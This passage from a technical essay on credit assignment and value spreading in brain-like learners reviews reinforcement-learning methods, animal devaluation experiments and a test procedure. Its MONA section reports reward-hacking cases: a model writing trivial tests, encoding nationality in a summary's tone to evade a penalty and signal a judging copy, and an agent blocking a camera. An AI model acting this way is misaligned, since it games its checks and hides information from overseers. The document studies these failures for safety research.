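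A designer would find it hard to decide which interruptions to ignore. A sudden smile might trigger the orienting reflex and switch off learning when it is most needed. The machine's own actions can also cause an interruption. If noisy printing brings an angry colleague into the room, skipping the update prevents the machine from learning to print more quietly.

The machine might also learn to influence credit assignment. Byrnes thinks people can't control it directly but can affect it indirectly, just as he can't cry at will but can summon a few tears by imagining kittens in the cold rain. A machine that could distract itself just before bad news might keep a failing plan attractive.

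### Restricting what a predictor can credit

The controls so far act on the timing or strength of updates, but Byrnes points out that a predictor's wiring also matters, because each Thought Assessor can credit only the concepts it receives as inputs. An assessor that receives signals only from the visual cortex can base its predictions only on visual patterns. He suggests that rats associate nausea with tastes and not with sounds partly because the assessor for nausea receives taste signals and few or no sound signals.

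He gives two reasons why a brain might benefit from such a restriction. First, a predictor with fewer candidates learns faster if the right ones are among them. Second, the most accurate predictor isn't always the best one for the whole system. The second reason applies to the designer too, who doesn't want the machine to value the lamp even though it may help predict the reward.

If the lamp isn't an input to the value predictor, it has no weight to change, so it can't gain value at any lambda, including through bootstrapping or replay. In the earlier example, "person satisfied" and "lamp on" shared the value equally, at 0.5 each. Without the lamp as an input, "person satisfied" would get the full 1.

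However, another feature can get the lamp's credit. If the machine works only in the evening, "evening" is active whenever the lamp is on, so it gets the 0.5 instead. Removing too much can also leave out the feature that should get credit. A predictor given only camera images can't represent satisfaction separately from its appearance, so it has to credit the smile.

The designer must also know which signals carry which concepts. This is easier for raw inputs, such as a microphone, than for learned concepts, which come without labels. One reader of Byrnes's series proposed keeping the reward signal out of the machine's inputs, so that the machine wouldn't form a concept of it and come to want it. The reader acknowledged this would fail if the machine inspected its own running program. Byrnes has vaguely imagined using interpretability tools, which examine what a network has learned, to find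 the concept of reward and disconnect it from the assessors.

### Selective credit in language models

Developers have tested several kinds of selective credit on language models. They often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and an attempt can contain thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GRPO, a widely used method, compares the rewards from several attempts at each problem, then gives every token within an attempt the same credit. A useless search therefore gets as much credit as a useful one in the same attempt.

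#### One-step credit for each segment

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models to answer questions by searching a text collection or running code. They divided each attempt into segments at the points where the model used a tool. In one segment the model writes a search or code, in the next it summarizes what came back, and in the last it answers. A critic estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each boundary, and each segment's credit is the change in that estimate, which is a one-step error with lambda at 0.

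They chose a lambda of 0 because a higher value mixes the results of later segments into the credit for earlier ones. For example, if a good search raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, a careless summary then lowers it to 0.3, and the answer is wrong, a higher lambda would reduce the credit for the search.

| Segment | Credit at lambda 0 | Credit at lambda 0.5 | Credit at lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
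| Search | +0.30 | +0.03 | −0.40 |
| Summary | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| Answer | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

At lambda 1, the model learns to avoid the good search. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this setting never gives positive credit to a segment of a failed attempt or negative credit to a segment of a successful one.

Kumar and colleagues tested five values of lambda on a 3-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per value. The average score across five sets of questions stayed at about 48 for lambdas of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, then fell to 44.8 when lambda was 0.5 and to 40.9 when it was 1.

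The position of the boundaries mattered too. Placing the same number of boundaries at line breaks lowered the score from 48.0 to 43.6, and placing them at random lowered it to 42.2. The critic also had to be accurate before the main training began. Without its preliminary training, the score at lambda 0 was 39.8, lower than the score at lambda 1 with a trained critic.

The model also learned to skip tool use when this precursor was unnecessary. A larger version, with 7 billion parameters, used tools on 39% of the questions it could originally answer without them. A comparison method with a lambda of 0.95 used tools on 83% of such questions and answered them less accurately. The two methods differed in other ways, so lambda may explain only part of the gap.

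This supports setting lambda to 0 for the actor, but not for the critic. Kumar and colleagues trained the critic to predict the final reward directly from every boundary, as a Monte Carlo method does, so value reaches the start of an attempt immediately. Their method limits which actions get credit for a change in value, but not which situations have value.

#### Traces for selected tokens

In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a long trace, with a lambda of 0.9, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as the reward for a correct answer in mathematics. Their trace includes only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. They reasoned that these tokens often mark turning points in an argument. Veronica Chelu and colleagues had proposed a related rule for critics in 2022, but the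 2026 version trains the actor and uses no critic.

On five sets of mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved an average of 64.7% within 16 attempts. It solved 61.1% when Mou and colleagues filled the trace with randomly chosen tokens instead, so choosing tokens by uncertainty helped. Selection also made training steadier than letting every token into the trace. With 8 billion parameters, the selective trace beat GRPO by an average of 2.6 percentage points across three problem sets but did 11 points worse on one of them.

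The method emphasizes some precursors without excluding any, because tokens outside the trace still get ordinary credit from the final answer. With lambda at 0.9 and no discounting, a selected token in the middle of a long answer gets up to about ten times as much credit as an unselected one. A similar rule in the office machine would favor moments of hesitation. Routine steps would get less credit, but a siren heard during a difficult decision could get more.

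#### A fixed window of turns

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models on research questions that could take up to 60 searches and page visits. After each turn, they used an unchanging copy of the original model to estimate how likely the correct answer was, given everything found so far. A turn earns credit if it closes part of the remaining gap, and halving the gap earns the same credit whether the gap is large or small.

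One-step credit would miss some useful work. A search may only produce a list of links, so the estimate doesn't rise until the model opens the right page on the next turn. Tao and colleagues therefore credited each turn with a weighted average of the changes in the estimate over that turn and the next two, with weights of about 41%, 33% and 26%.

On a benchmark of difficult research questions, training with a moderate credit window raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 7.2% to 35.6%. The model reached 30.0% both with GRPO and without credit for individual turns. The longest window tested gave 28.9%, probably because it credited turns for loosely related later events. These were single training runs, so small differences may not mean much, but the moderate window clearly did better than either the longest window or no credit for individual turns.

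As in the other two methods, credit still reached far beyond the window. Every turn also received credit for the final answer, with a larger weight than the credit for individual turns. Unusually, though, the model that produces the value estimates never changes, so repeated training can't make value spread backward through them.

#### What carries over to a brain-like learner

The designer of a brain-like learner would lack some of what makes these methods work. Tool calls mark clear boundaries in the text, but one thought often runs into the next. Tao and colleagues' method needs the correct answer during training, and nobody can supply one for whether a person is truly satisfied. The methods also train the model to produce some actions more often, but don't attach value to individual concepts, so they can't show whether the model would come to want those concepts in new situations.

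### Shortening the horizon instead of the trace

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses a problem closer to the designer's. The problem is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately. The office machine might spend Monday persuading someone that a budget is nearly hopeless, so that a mediocre result on Tuesday earns a delighted smile.

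MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of whether the action seems useful for the future. The overseer judges this without waiting to see what happens. Ignoring later rewards is the same as setting gamma to 0.

This differs from setting lambda to 0. When lambda is 0, the one-step error still includes the value of the next state, so value from Tuesday's smile eventually reaches Monday's pessimism. Setting gamma to 0 reduces the error to r − V(s), and no value passes back however often the machine repeats the errand. The ordinary trace also disappears, whatever the lambda, because it is multiplied by γλ at each step.

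#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. The model received one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward, but the programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

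The second task was to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than an English applicant's identical finances, without mentioning either nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

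The third experiment is the most directly relevant to lambda. In a simple grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behavior by value iteration, which moves value back one step per round, much as one-step updates do on each trial. With one round, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended, but with enough rounds it learned to block the camera. The number of rounds determined how far ahead the agent effectively planned, even though each round moved value back only one step.

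Designers can choose a horizon between these extremes, such as five steps. Rewards beyond the horizon have no direct influence, whereas a discount only makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. Longer horizons usually improved performance and made cheating more likely.

#### What MONA costs

An agent trained this way misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. The researchers thought this loss was too great for the AI systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

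MONA also does not address reward hacking in a single step. The agent still gets as much reward as before for flattering someone to get an immediate smile, and it has a new reason to make its actions look good to the overseer.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterward. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision an unchanging copy of the model made after reading each summary, and the trained model soon learned to pass nationality to this copy through the summary's tone. In the extreme case, an overseer who bases approval on the final result recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the camera result and has begun to test learned forms of approval between these extremes.

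#### MONA in a brain-like learner

Persistent thoughts would weaken the limit without removing it. An intention that lasts through a ten-step errand is still active when the reward arrives, so it gets credit even when gamma is 0. But the nine steps without a reward lower its weight. If the intention is the only feature, its weight settles at an average of about 0.1, compared with 0.92 when gamma is 0.99.

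Foresight is a larger problem. MONA removes the training incentive to prepare a later reward hack, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still carry one out for other reasons. An agent that values satisfied people and can plan might work out for itself that lowering people's expectations on Monday will make them easier to satisfy on Tuesday.

Byrnes leaves discounting out of his circuit, so a designer would have to shorten the horizon another way. The closest equivalent would be to stop the assessors from learning from their own predictions and train them only on signals the Steering Subsystem issues from its own evidence. The assessors would then predict only a fraction of a second ahead. In Byrnes's example of a 30-second climb to fetch a sweater, the overseer's approval would have to motivate each step, apart from any value the thought of the sweater still had.

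## Testing whether unwanted precursors have gained value

Suppose a designer has tried to keep value from spreading, but the office machine still checks figures. Checking may have gained a stored value of its own, or the machine may check only because it predicts that doing so will lead to a satisfied person. As long as checking works, the machine behaves the same way in both cases. Unwanted value can also exist without showing in behavior. If the desk lamp is always on, the machine never has a chance to seek it, however much value the lamp has gained.

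Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals because they can't read a stored value out of a rat's brain. They have developed tests that distinguish between the explanations by changing what the animal expects or what it can work for.

### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation removes the reward's value and tests whether the animal keeps pursuing what used to lead to it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food from the lever and others to dislike the free food. In a test where the lever produced nothing, the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the others.

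Pressing the lever had never given these rats food they disliked, so a value stored for pressing would not have changed. They must have used what they knew about the food the lever produced. The comparison group rules out the aversion training itself as the cause.

Rats sometimes fail this test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike their sugar pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats when it produced nothing, and pressed less only when the pellets returned. The continued pressing is what a stored value would produce, but the later drop could be new learning. A tester who delivers the devalued reward during the test can't separate the effects of stored value from those of new learning.

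In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) applied the method to a precursor further back. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected earlier performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

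A second experiment suggests that the earlier action, like the later one, depended on what the rats thought of the sugar rather than on a stored value. All the rats became ill right after the sugar session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action, although the rats had not performed that action in the meantime. They had to taste the sugar again to find out that they now disliked it. A tester therefore has to check that the devaluation has reached whatever guides the action before treating continued pursuit as evidence of stored value.

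### Working for the precursor alone

A test of conditioned reinforcement gives the animal a new action that produces only a cue. If the animal works for the cue, the cue has some value to it. But the animal might be hoping for the food that used to follow the cue, so in the strongest version of the test, experimenters devalue the food first. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) did this in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, using a cue that came before sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue after the sugar had become associated with illness, as Rigoli (2025) recounts in *On the origin of the reward function*.

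Rigoli concludes that the cue had become a reward in its own right. Under TD learning, the cue may only have had a stored value, and the rats had not yet had the experience that would lower it. The difference matters to a designer because an ordinary stored value should fade if the cue keeps appearing with nothing after it, and a short test can't show whether this one would.

The value of cues further from the reward may depend even less on what the reward is now worth. Rigoli describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla in which a light came before food, and later a tone came before the light. When Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

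Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, showed that the order of training decides whether an early cue gains value. They played 22 rats one sound followed by a second, 12 times, with no food. Over the next four days, they followed the second sound with sugar pellets 48 times. The rats then pressed a lever to hear the second sound but not the first. Yet they went to the food port more for the first sound than for a comparison sound, so they had connected the first sound with food.

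Sharpe and colleagues reversed the order with another 15 rats, pairing the second sound with food before pairing the two sounds. These rats worked for both sounds. A one-step update predicts this difference, because the error is positive, and the first sound gains value, only if the second sound already has value when the two are paired. Otherwise the error is zero.

The visits to the food port seem to have come from inference. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* found that rats responded less to such a first sound after the food was devalued. Sharpe and colleagues were surprised that the rats didn't also work for the sound, since inferred value has supported conditioned reinforcement in other experiments. A machine that plans well might work for a precursor even if it has stored no value for it, so this test is safest when combined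 with devaluation.

### Approaching the cue instead of the food

Sign-tracking is a simpler indication that a precursor has become attractive. A lever slides out of the wall for eight seconds, then a food pellet drops into a nearby tray regardless of what the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and press or handle it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait.

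Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, compared two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in unfamiliar places and the other for low activity. The high-activity rats became sign-trackers and the low-activity rats became goal-trackers, and both learned at the same rate. In a later test, the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear for two seconds, without food. Both groups worked for the lever, but the sign-trackers worked more.

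Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of five rats from each line over six sessions. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as expected of a TD error. In goal-trackers, neither response changed reliably, although these rats predicted the food just as well. Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers from ordinary stock showed the same patterns.

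The researchers then gave rats a dopamine-receptor blocker during seven training sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as goal-trackers that had never received the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is necessary for learning to find a cue attractive, but not for every kind of learning about what the cue predicts.

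Other results support the link between dopamine and sign-tracking:

- *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* found that neurons in the accumbens responded less and less to the reward in sign-trackers, but not in goal-trackers.
- Herring, Hafenbreidel and colleagues (2026), in *A Distinct Adolescent Profile for Activity and Dopamine Release*, measured a larger dopamine response to the cue in sign-trackers. The groups were small (four sign-trackers, five goal-trackers and six in between), and the size of the response accounted for only 16% of the variation in lever pressing. They lost the signal when rats ate, so they couldn't check the response to food.
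- Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats and then made the sugar reward unpleasant for some of them. These rats visited the sugar's location less when the lever appeared, but their interest in the lever did not fall. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that later work has contested this finding.

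The evidence is weaker for the claim that goal-tracking needs no dopamine. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn both goal-tracking and sign-tracking, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking.

The two dopamine patterns also depend on the time between trials. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, left an average of 60 seconds between trials for seven rats and 120 seconds for twelve. The rats with long gaps did more sign-tracking, but their dopamine still responded to both the lever and the food after training. The rats with short gaps did more goal-tracking, especially early in training, yet they showed the textbook pattern, in which dopamine responds to the lever but not to the food.

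Lee and colleagues were testing a prediction of the model described in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, which gives separate values to features such as the lever and the food tray. In the model, a rat that visits the tray between trials finds it empty, which lowers the tray's value and makes the next pellet a surprise again. The rats spent about 15 seconds of each long gap between trials at the tray and 7 seconds of each short one. If this explanation is right, the goal-trackers' steady response to food could still be a prediction error, because visits to the empty tray keep lowering its value.

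A rat can use a cue to predict food without being drawn to it. Similarly, a brain-like learner's model of the world might correctly represent that the lamp is on before every reward while its value predictor assigns the lamp no value. A designer therefore has to check the value predictor that steers the machine's choices, because knowledge of the connection elsewhere in the machine would not show that the lamp has gained value.

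### A procedure for a machine

AI researchers already have a behavioral test that resembles devaluation. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes training an agent in a world with two places where a task can end, changing the rewards, and then retraining the agent only near one of those places. A good planner should immediately change its route wherever it starts. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), which refined the test, cautions that the score separates agents that adapt from those that don't but reveals little else about how they learn, since very different internal processes can produce the same behavior.

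A designer can also look inside the machine. The following procedure adapts the animal tests and runs them on saved copies of the machine, so that testing doesn't change the original.

1. Stop all learning, replay and planning. Read the value of a plain situation, then read it again with one precursor added. The difference is the precursor's own stored value. Do the same for a control, such as a sound that has never come before a reward.
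2. Turn planning back on and repeat the readings. Any increase is value the machine infers from what the precursor leads to.
3. Change the reward circuit so that a satisfied person produces no reward. Let the machine experience only the last step until the value of that step is zero, then repeat the readings for the earlier precursors.
4. Offer a new action that produces the precursor and nothing else. Let the actor learn while the critic stays fixed, and see whether the machine chooses this action more often than one that produces the control.
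5. Repeat these tests throughout training, to find out when each precursor gains value and whether it is still gaining.

If value is a weighted sum of features, the first reading is the precursor's weight. With a neural network, the lamp may add a lot of value in the office and none in a corridor, so the designer needs readings in many situations. Some combinations will be unlike anything in the network's training data, which makes their values hard to interpret.

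The actor may keep a strong tendency to seek a precursor after the critic stops assigning it value, since what they learn is stored separately. Step 4 covers this problem, which reading values can miss.

### A simulation of the budget errand

A small simulation would show what each result looks like before anyone tries the procedure on a complicated machine. It can reuse the ten-step errand from the example of a lasting intention, with gamma at 1 and a separate feature for each step. A siren sounds five steps before the reward, on the first trial only. The simulation uses replacing traces so that long-lasting features get no extra credit.

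The designer would vary four things:

- lambda: 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1
- the learning rate: 0.05 or 0.2
- the number of trials before the reading: 20, 100 or 500
- the intention to help: absent, or active at every step

The errand is deterministic, so 16 training runs with three readings each cover every combination. One more run, with gamma at 0 and no intention, gives an example of a bound that should hold.

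The numbers in the table are predictions from the equations, not experimental results. Each is the value of the whole situation ten steps before the reward. The first two columns of values use the formula for a fixed chain.

| Learning rate | Trials | Lambda 0, no intention | Lambda 0.9, no intention | Lambda 0, with intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | almost 0 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
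| 0.05 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A true bound would keep the reading at zero after 500 trials at both learning rates. The reading should stay at zero in the run with gamma at 0.

Early in training, a delay in credit reaching a precursor looks the same as a limit on how far credit spreads. With lambda at 0 and a learning rate of 0.05, a designer who stopped after 100 trials would measure a precursor value of 0.03 and might wrongly conclude that the bound had held. Changing the learning rate can reveal the mistake, because quadrupling it should make the value arrive about four times as early. The equations predict a value of 0.55 after 200 trials at a learning rate of 0.05, and 0.56 after 50 trials at 0.2.

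A leak through a shared feature would show up on the first trial. With lambda at 0 and the lower learning rate, the value ten steps back should be 0.05 after that trial, whereas it would be zero without the intention feature. Measuring each feature's contribution separately would then locate the leak. After 20 trials, nearly all of the 0.63 in the table should come from the intention feature rather than the step's own feature.

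Devaluation should again separate these cases. Suppose that after 500 trials the learner repeats only the last step, without reward, until that step's value reaches zero. Without an intention, the value ten steps back should stay at 1.0 whatever lambda is, because the learner has not returned to that earlier step and its trace is zero. If the intention is active during the devaluation, the value ten steps back should fall to 0.5, because the intention and the last step's own feature each lose 0.5.

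If a machine had stored no value for the early step and relied only on planning, the step's value should drop to zero as soon as the machine's model of the reward changed. A reading of 0.5 could therefore look like a mixture of stored value and planning. Repeating the devaluation with the intention switched off would settle whether it is one, since the early step should then keep its full value of 1.0.

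The siren's weight has to be measured separately, because the siren sounds only in the first trial and the value of the step it accompanied doesn't reflect that weight. With lambda at 0.9, the weight should be 0.033 at the lower learning rate and 0.13 at the higher one, and stay there through all 500 trials. With lambda at 0, it should be exactly zero in every run. A higher weight would mean that the program was replaying the first trial or had failed to clear its trace.
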